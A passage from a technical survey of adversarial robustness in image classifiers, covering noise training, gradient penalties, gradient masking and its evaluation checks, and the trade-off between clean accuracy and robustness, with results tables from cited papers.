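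*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that training with small amounts of noise helps convolutional networks in noisy conditions, whatever the type of noise, but that high intensities lower accuracy.

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) add noise in only about one in five passes through the data and rescale the weight updates in those passes. They report gains on CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Convolutional networks gained more from impulse noise, and vision transformers gained more from Gaussian noise. These tests measure robustness to corruption and changes of style, not to adversarial attacks.

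Their explanation for impulse noise needs a qualification. If each pixel value turns black or white with probability $q$, the average change to the image is $q(\tfrac12 - x)$, so unlike Gaussian noise it has a first-order effect on the loss:

$$q\,\big(\tfrac12 - x\big)\cdot\nabla_x L$$

Wiemann and colleagues call this term an approximate Jacobian penalty, because the gradient's length limits its size. But the term can be negative, so training can lower it without shrinking the gradient. It measures how the loss changes as the image fades towards uniform grey. Impulse noise may therefore train some tolerance of low contrast, which Gaussian noise does not do.

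### Noise training with almost unlimited data

Learning to classify noisy images is itself hard. One of Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.15$, reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy on noisy test images was 62.2%. The remaining errors were spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images were misclassified at least 0.1% of the time when noise was added. Under the half-space model, an error rate that high implies that a misclassified point lies within 0.31 of the clean image.

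In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) avoided a shortage of data by generating images with a program. Each image shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these images, none of them repeated, was 98.75% accurate on clean 60-by-60-pixel images. A PGD attack with 100 steps and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.15 reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. After training with noise at $\sigma = 0.08$, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

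The program can also compute the correct label for any curve, so Kindermans and Staats measured each image's difficulty by how much they had to change the curve's parameters to flip its true label. Smaller changes meant harder images. The label flipped within the smallest distance they tried for about 6% of all test images, compared with 53% of the images that the ordinary network misclassified without any attack. Attacks on the ordinary network succeeded on both easy and difficult images, while attacks on the noise-trained network succeeded mainly on difficult ones, where a crossing was hard to see.

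They attribute the result to adversarial perturbations moving an image outside the set that the program can produce, where the network has had no training. Noise widens the region that training covers. When they attacked the ordinary network by changing the curve's parameters, so that every altered image was still one the program could draw, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

However, the attack was weak relative to the noise. On a linear score, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.15 has only 1.9 times the effect of one standard deviation of noise at $\sigma = 0.08$. Spread over 3,600 pixels, it changes each by about 0.0025, less than a third of the change per pixel under the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely. The experiment shows that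 noise training can work well against PGD when data are plentiful and the noise is large compared with the attack. Neither condition holds for photographs with a few thousand examples per class at the usual budgets.

### Noise training and adversarial training in PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a much larger scale, with 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures. It mainly measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a correctly classified image keeps its label when random noise is added. It also tests the networks against four attacks: 10-step PGD, 20-step PGD, 20-step Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack.

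The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The test noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 or 0.12. The last column is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise is added, calculated as clean accuracy times probabilistic robustness.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Keeps label, 0.03 | Keeps label, 0.12 | Right before and after, 0.12 |
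|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | – | 99.41% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

Training on uniform noise gave no robustness under AutoAttack, as the linear model predicts. The noise changed each pixel value by at most about 0.03. An attack confined to the same range can shift a linear model's score by up to 96 times the standard deviation of the shift caused by the noise. For Kindermans and Staats, that ratio was 1.9.

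Adversarial training had the highest probabilistic robustness of these four methods at both noise levels. *PRBench* suggests that there may therefore be little practical need for methods aimed specifically at random noise. But the measure ignores every image that a network gets wrong without noise, and the adversarially trained network gets many more wrong. Over all test images, training on Gaussian noise does just as well at 0.12 and much better at 0.03, where 92.8% of images are classified correctly both before and after noise is added, against 83.5% for adversarial training. When the test noise is itself Gaussian, noise training does better by the same calculation at a radius of 0.08 (86.1% against 81.0%), but adversarial training does better at 0.12 (76.7% against 65.8%). Someone who expects only mild noise and no attacker would do better with noise training, which also took 3 seconds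 per pass through the data instead of 30.

One method aimed at random noise trains on the worst of several noise samples for each image. The trained network kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

### Penalising the stretch between noisy neighbours

Noise can also serve to measure a network's slope during training. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, pair each training image $x$ with a noisy copy $y$ and add the penalty

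$$\max\!\big(0,\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2^2 - L^2\|x-y\|_2^2\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of features, and $L$ is the target for its Lipschitz constant. They set $L = 0.032$ and compared three kinds of final layer on the same features. They trained a linear classifier together with $\phi$, then fixed $\phi$ and fitted a support vector machine and a prototype classifier, which picks the class whose stored example is nearest. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 or 40 steps from one random start, and Carlini–Wagner. They did not run AutoAttack.

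On MNIST, a network with both the penalty and the prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The results on colour images were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the prototype classifier at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.194 with or without the penalty. For the other two classifiers on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a clear gain at small budgets in its results section but no improvement in its discussion. Overall, the choice of final layer mattered more than the penalty.

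Part of the difficulty is that random neighbours measure the average stretch over all directions, while an attacker needs only the largest. For small noise, the penalty compares $L$ with $\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$ and $d$ is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a network could stretch one direction by $0.032\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.8$, flatten all the others, and still meet the target on average. The trained network failed even this weaker condition, since 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the target, compared with 25% on MNIST. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe the robustness they report as empirical, not certified.

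### Observation noise in robot policies

Gradient penalties have also reached robotics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, work with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. During reinforcement learning, they penalise

$$\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\|_2^2$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the chosen action $a$ given the observation $s$, and they cap the penalty so that it cannot dominate training. Although they call this Jacobian regularisation, it is the double-backpropagation penalty for cross-entropy with the chosen action in place of the correct label. A second penalty discourages abrupt changes in the model's actions from one update to the next, and training also adds noise to observations and actions.

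They tested the models on simulated manipulation tasks with five disturbances of the camera image: shifting, rotation, colour changes, occlusion and erased patches. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 80.8% for an earlier reinforcement-learning method without the penalties and 80.6% for the best model trained only on demonstrations. With noise in the robot's actions instead, the rates were 54.8%, 50.5% and 53.5%, respectively. Removing either penalty lowered performance in a test that combined image rotation with action noise, so the input-gradient penalty probably helps.

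None of these tests used adversarial attacks or random pixel noise. Shifting or rotating a picture changes many pixel values by large amounts, far outside the neighbourhood that a gradient penalty flattens. This may be why the gain on camera disturbances was under two points.

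## Tests with stronger attacks: real robustness or hidden gradients

A gradient penalty trains a network to have small input gradients, and the usual attacks find errors by following input gradients. If such an attack fails on a penalised network, the nearest error may be further away, or the attack may have missed it. Finlay and Oberman point out that several earlier defences aimed for small gradients and turned out only to hide errors from attacks, so researchers now regard the approach with suspicion.

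### How a flat spot can hide a nearby error

Suppose an attacker can change a single input value by up to 0.03 in either direction. The loss stays at 0.1 until the change reaches 0.02, then rises with a slope of 300 to 3.1 at 0.03.

```
3.1 |                              ____
    |                             /
    |                            /
    |                           /
0.7 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - / - - -   label wrong above this line
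0.1 |_________________________/
    +---------------+---------+----+---
   -0.03            0       0.02  0.03   change in input
```

With two classes, the label is wrong once the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens when the input changes by 0.022. But the slope at the original input is zero, so the fast gradient sign method does not change the input, and PGD started there never moves. The gradient penalty is also zero at this input, so training does nothing to remove the ramp. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference version of the penalty also misses the ramp, because it sets the search direction to zero when the gradient is zero.

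Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, both attacks use only the gradient's sign, not its size. A slope of +0.000001 along the flat part would move the input to the error, while a slope of −0.000001 would move it to the other end of the budget, where the label is still correct. Scaling gradients down therefore does not stop these attacks unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero.

With one input value, random guesses would soon find the error because about 13% of the allowed range lies beyond 0.022. In an image, random changes to thousands of values mostly cancel out, so random guesses would almost never reach a ramp that depends on all of them together.

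### Gradient masking and the defences that failed

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They showed that an attacker can get around such a defence by training a substitute network on the target model's outputs and using the substitute to compute perturbations.

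In one test, they trained a network on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Perturbations computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while those computed on the substitute succeeded 38.54%. An attacker with full access can do anything an attacker without it can, so the direct attack must have missed many nearby errors. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, both success rates were below 1.5%.

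Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes how to mask the gradients of any network. A staircase function placed in front of the network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 evenly spaced levels. Ordinary image files are about this coarse already, so the network works as before and makes the same errors. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero at almost every point.

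CLEVER estimates a network's robustness from gradients at randomly chosen points, and it would rate this network as highly robust. Finlay and Oberman used the same statistical technique to estimate the slopes and first-order errors in their robustness bounds, so those bounds cannot show whether a gradient penalty masks gradients.

An attacker can defeat the staircase by keeping it when computing the network's output and ignoring it when computing the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this method and others against nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing or wrong, varied at random, or were too large or too small to use. Against the randomised defences, the attack averaged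 the gradient over many random draws.

Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other failed partly. Four had 0% accuracy under the new attacks. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed none of the symptoms and kept 47% accuracy. None of the seven was a gradient penalty, so these failures are a reason to test gradient penalties carefully, not direct evidence against them.

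### What each check can rule out

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masked gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) later published a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they stress that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The table includes the checks most relevant to gradient penalties.

| Check | Warning sign | Why a good result is not proof |
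|---|---|---|
| Attack without gradients | It finds errors that gradient attacks missed | Searching thousands of pixel values without gradients is inefficient |
| Transfer from another network | Transferred perturbations succeed more often than direct ones | The two networks may have different errors |
| More steps or a different loss | Accuracy keeps falling | Every run may get stuck in the same way |
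| Fewer steps | One step succeeds more often than many | Both attacks may fail |
| Larger budget | Accuracy barely falls, or never reaches zero | The attack may still miss small perturbations |
| Gaussian noise | Accuracy is no better than an ordinary network's | Random noise rarely points towards the nearest error |

The noise check comes from Ford and colleagues. They took several ImageNet defences already known to work only by hiding gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing, and measured accuracy in Gaussian noise. None of the defences improved it, so this simple test would have exposed them all without any attack. However, these defences all altered the image before classification, so the result may not apply to defences that change how the network is trained.

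The noise check can also make a robust network look weak or a weak one look robust. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small attacks but does worse in noise than an ordinary network. In *PRBench*, training on uniform noise made predictions more stable in noise but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero.

### Results for gradient penalties

Finlay and Oberman tested their networks with four attacks: PGD, Carlini–Wagner, the Boundary attack (which needs no gradients) and LogBarrier (which does not rely on the slope at the original image). PGD found the closest error on most images, but another attack found a closer one on a significant portion, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness. The penalised networks did far better than ordinary ones even against all four attacks combined, but the pooled figures do not show whether PGD missed more errors on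 penalised networks than on adversarially trained ones.

The CIFAR-10 experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues allows that comparison. They attacked both networks at 8/255, first with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts and then with AutoAttack.

| Training | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 46.66% | 39.60% | 7.06 points |
| Adversarial | 48.85% | 42.05% | 6.80 points |

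If the penalty had only kept PGD from finding errors, the network trained with it should have lost much more accuracy under stronger attacks than the adversarially trained network did. With the alignment method of Lin and colleagues, by comparison, accuracy was 55 points lower under a targeted attack than under PGD.

The penalised ImageNet network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues remained robust to longer attacks, additional attacks and transferred perturbations, and its accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also tried PGD steps along the gradient instead of its signs, keeping the $\ell_\infty$ budget. This attack was weaker, as the first-order theory predicts, leaving 65% accuracy compared with 54% for the sign-based steps.

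Label smoothing leaves a small doubt about the transfer test. This common technique trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) argues that it smooths the loss only close to the data, which can mask gradients and inflate measured robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train both ImageNet networks. The transferred perturbations came from the adversarially trained one, whose gradients may therefore have been somewhat misleading. AutoAttack's random search avoids this problem because it uses no gradients.

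Gradient penalties also appear to pass the noise check. Randomized smoothing certified far more CIFAR-10 images for Finlay and Oberman's penalised network than for an ordinary one, so the penalty must have made the network much more accurate on noisy images. The combined evidence is strong that these penalties moved errors further from the original images, although it comes from only a few training recipes.

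### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can mask gradients unintentionally. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B this way, and it lost most of its robustness to PGD even though each training attack started from a random point, a common remedy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared several defences and found masked gradients in three networks. Two came from one-step training with a budget of 16/255, and the third had artificially clipped gradients.

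A simple example shows how the failure can arise. Let $u$ be the fraction of the budget that the attacker uses in the direction of the gradient, and suppose the loss is

$$L(u) = 0.1 + 12\,u(1-u)$$

The one-step attack jumps to $u = 1$, where the loss is 0.1, the same as on the clean image, so training on that point barely changes the network. PGD takes smaller steps and reaches the peak at $u = 0.5$, where the loss is 3.1.

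The slope at the clean image is 12, so a gradient penalty computed there would be large. This may be why the penalised Swin-B did not collapse. A finite difference across the whole budget would be zero, as expected, since it is equivalent to one-step adversarial training. In the earlier example with a flat spot, the gradient at the image was zero, but a full-budget step in the right direction would have revealed the error. Measuring the slope at the image and measuring the loss at the edge of the budget therefore miss different errors.

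### Penalties on curvature and changes in the gradient

Other penalties measure how the loss or its gradient changes around the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalise

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient and $h$ is a chosen distance. For small $h$, this difference is approximately $h$ times the curvature along $z$.

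Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use the largest error of the straight-line approximation within the budget:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

An attack can raise the loss by at most the largest first-order rise plus $\gamma(x)$. The method therefore penalises both $\gamma(x)$ and the first-order change in the loss along the perturbation where the error is largest. Finding that perturbation requires an inner search, which takes away part of the computational advantage that makes gradient penalties attractive.

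Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, aim to prevent catastrophic overfitting. To one-step adversarial training they add the penalty

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. In the example with the peak, the gradient reverses direction beyond $u = 0.5$. The cosine there is −1, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 2.

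These penalties can also miss a nearby error. If the flat part in the example with the flat spot had a tiny upward slope, the curvature penalty would be zero for a distance $h$ below 0.02 but about 90,000 for $h = 0.025$. The local-linearity error would be about 3 at the edge of the budget but zero all along the flat part, so a gradient-based search for its maximum would get stuck if it started there.

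An ordinary gradient penalty already reduces these quantities indirectly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured local linearity by taking two random points near each image and comparing the loss at a point between them with the value on a straight line between their losses. The average error was 0.00355 for the ordinary Swin-B, 0.0000186 for the penalised one and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient penalty reduced the error about 190-fold, but the adversarially trained model's error was less than half the penalised model's.

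Finlay and Oberman measured a case where such a difference appears only at some distance from the image. They compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with a weak $\ell_2$ penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) with one trained adversarially at 2/255. The average gradient norms were similar, at 0.58 and 0.63. The largest first-order error within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 was an estimated 0.08 for both networks, but within a distance of 1 it was 0.50 for the penalised network and 0.32 for the adversarially trained one.

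### Robustness that vanished when the norm changed

Testing with only one attack can be misleading, as a recent case shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label at random, partly according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward if the label is correct. They compared a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way with one of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

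| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Perturbations from an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The $\ell_2$ result cannot reflect real robustness. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74, so every adversarial example the $\ell_\infty$ attack found was also within the $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0. The true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 15.76%, and the $\ell_2$ attack missed errors on more than half of the test images.

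The larger-budget check would also have raised suspicion, because raising the $\ell_2$ budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the network's accuracy only from 71.17% to 69.05%. Under AutoAttack, the lowest accuracies were 11.96% with reinforcement learning and 11.6% with ordinary training. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes errors harder to find with gradients but does not remove them.

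The network's gradients were on average only about 10% shorter than the ordinary network's, but they differed more in direction. During PGD, the cosine similarity between one step's gradient and the next was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network, so successive steps partly cancelled out. The $\ell_2$ attack was also weak, even against an ordinary ResNet-18, which kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, fourteen times the usual one.

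Adding reinforcement learning to one-step adversarial training improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 38.49% with reinforcement learning and 25.08% for the same adversarial training without it. The lowest accuracies under AutoAttack were 32.41% with it and 19.55% without. Unstable gradients in one version of a method therefore do not rule out a real benefit in another.

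### Transfer between smooth models

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) reports in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* that making networks smoother by lowering their Lipschitz constants makes each one more robust, but also makes adversarial examples computed on one network more likely to fool another.

Ensembles combine the predictions of several networks and work best when the networks make different errors. If a perturbation that fools one network usually fools the others, the ensemble adds little protection. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's remedy, LOTOS, trains the corresponding layers of each pair of networks to be most sensitive in different directions.

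The transfer is probably easier because smooth networks respond to similar features. The gradients of both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B follow the edges in the image, so perturbations that fool one network should often fool the other. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network lowered the penalised network's accuracy about 60% as much as PGD run directly on it. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that perturbations computed on their penalised networks fooled every other network they tested.

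Transfer tests of a smooth network should therefore include perturbations computed on another smooth network, because those from an ordinary network may be too weak. The attack must also succeed on the network used to compute the perturbations. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy was 48.45% under perturbations computed with $\ell_2$ PGD on the reinforcement-learning network, but 5.81% under perturbations computed on an ordinary network.

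## Measurements of the cost in clean accuracy

Networks trained to be robust to small perturbations have usually been less accurate on unperturbed images. For the Swin-B trained on ImageNet, the gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy from 84.19% to 77.78%, and adversarial training lowered it to 77.20%. The loss depends partly on how strongly training enforces smoothness, and researchers disagree about whether any loss is unavoidable.

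### Varying the strength of the penalty

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of $2-\lambda$ and the gradient penalty a weight of $\lambda$, then varied $\lambda$. To save computation, they trained the Swin-B from $\lambda = 1.2$ for another 30 epochs at each new value. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.2 to 1.4 increases the ratio of the penalty's weight to the clean loss's weight from 1.5 to 2.3, so to first order the network trains against a one-step attack of 9.3/255 instead of 6/255.

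At $\lambda = 1.4$, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest for any weight tested, and clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. The first 6.4 points of clean accuracy lost came with a gain of almost 52 points in robust accuracy, while the next 1.6 came with a gain of less than one. Even with the stronger penalty, the network was less accurate than the adversarially trained Swin-B on both measures.

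Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar curve on CIFAR-10. At first, as they strengthened the training, gradients and vulnerability fell with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Beyond a certain point, clean accuracy dropped quickly, even though many of the remaining adversarial perturbations were too faint for people to see.

### Late training and early stopping

The same experiments showed that the last few points of clean accuracy required much larger gradients. Even within a single training run, training beyond the point where the test loss was lowest made the network more accurate but much less robust. Vulnerability followed the test loss rather than the test error, so stopping training early worked as a defence.

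Growing confidence explains part of this. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant. With two classes, the loss gradient is the slope of the correct class's lead times the probability of the wrong class. Doubling all the scores doubles that slope. On a training image where the correct class leads by 5, it also cuts the wrong class's probability from 0.0067 to 0.000045, so the gradient shrinks about 74-fold. On a test image where the correct class trails by 5, the wrong class's probability stays close to 1, so the gradient doubles. Gradients can therefore shrink on the training images while they grow on the test images.

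But multiplying the scores changes no labels, so it cannot explain why attacks changed more labels late in training. The shape of the function must have changed too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training.

### When a gradient penalty raises clean accuracy

Drucker and Le Cun invented double backpropagation to make networks more accurate, and it can still do so when training data are scarce. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* compared double backpropagation with a randomly projected Jacobian penalty. The table gives clean test accuracy.

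| Training data | No penalty | Double backpropagation | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 97.25% | 97.95% | 97.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 55.63% | 57.45% | 59.24% |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images | 93.71% | 94.14% | 93.74% |

The first two rows are averages over ten random training sets. The last row is the best result from seven penalty weights, each run once, so its small gains may be due to chance.

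In another test, a network learned the curve $\sin(5x)$ from 100 noisy points. The best penalty weight cut the mean squared error from 0.00017 to 0.00002, but the largest weight flattened the curve and raised the error to 0.02. The penalty smoothed the curve both at and between the training points. The paper concludes that ordinary training does not find functions that are flat at the training points and steep elsewhere. That may be true with one input, where neighbouring points were about 0.02 apart. Images have thousands of input values and lie much further apart, which leaves more room for steep regions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images.

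The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that requiring smoothness rules out many bad functions that a small dataset cannot, but also rules out some good ones.

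### A problem in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a classification problem in which no amount of data removes the loss in clean accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

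With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so this attack cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

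After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs, and the second makes up 5% of clean ones. Classifying these inputs by the strong feature therefore gains 19 points of robust accuracy for every point of clean accuracy it loses. Any classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, which is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

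Smoothness can lower clean accuracy by removing features that are only weakly correlated with the label. In a linear classifier, giving a feature the weight $w$ adds $\eta |w|$ to the correct class's average lead but lets the attacker subtract $\epsilon |w|$, so under attack the feature is useful only if $\eta$ exceeds $\epsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues found that in linear classifiers for MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also gave a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

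### Separating the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

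This equation holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself imply a trade-off. In the paper's example of a trade-off, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches every $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

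Their training method, TRADES, minimises

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for the positive class and $\phi$ is a loss that is small for large positive values. The second term does not use the label. It penalises disagreement between the prediction at the image and the prediction at the worst nearby point, so it enforces smoothness over the whole budget. A smaller $\lambda$ strengthens it.

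Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested TRADES at three strengths against ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, going from the weakest setting to the strongest raised robust accuracy from 43.66% to 48.58% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.96% to 84.46%. An ordinary network reached 93.81% clean accuracy, so most of the loss had already occurred at the weakest setting. On Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, going from the middle setting to the strongest lowered clean accuracy from 90.75% to 88.92% without improving robustness.

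### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues object that the examples of an unavoidable trade-off, in which classes overlap or touch, do not resemble real images. For four image datasets, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances, leaving out a few mislabelled duplicates and very noisy images.

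| Dataset | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances between images of different classes are more than twice the budget, so two such images can't be perturbed into the same image. The budget for MNIST was 0.1, but the usual 0.3 would also meet this condition.

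Huster and colleagues had already shown that widely separated classes allow a classifier that is accurate, smooth and robust. Yang and colleagues construct one for classes at least $2r$ apart. It gives each class the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)$$

and chooses the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the order cannot change.

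The proof requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but the table covers only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but it matters more than they suggest. Data from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than 0.12, which is twice the perturbation budget. Yet no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. Large gaps between sampled images are therefore weak evidence that the classes themselves are separated.

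Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that people are both accurate and robust on most image tasks. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that robustness is compatible with high accuracy, but doesn't show that it is compatible with the highest benchmark scores.

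### A limit on the slope costs nothing by itself

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, show that a limit on the slope cannot by itself reduce accuracy. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing all its scores by $L$ gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same predictions, and so has the same clean accuracy and robustness. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the limit did not prevent very complicated decision boundaries.

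The cost also comes from asking for large margins. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues use the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)})$ and vary $\tau$. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an image 0.5 from the boundary can have a score of at most 0.5, so its loss is at least 0.47 at $\tau = 1$ but can be as low as 0.00005 at $\tau = 20$. With a large $\tau$, training mainly rewards putting each image on the correct side of the boundary. With a very small $\tau$, the loss is nearly a straight line, so training maximises the average margin and may misclassify some images to increase the margins of others. For some data, this makes the classifier barely better than guessing.

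With a well-chosen $\tau$, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert later designed a 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss. The architecture can therefore represent an accurate classifier, but no loss gave both results at once. They certified at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 (0.14), well below the usual 0.5.

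### Learning from a limited number of examples

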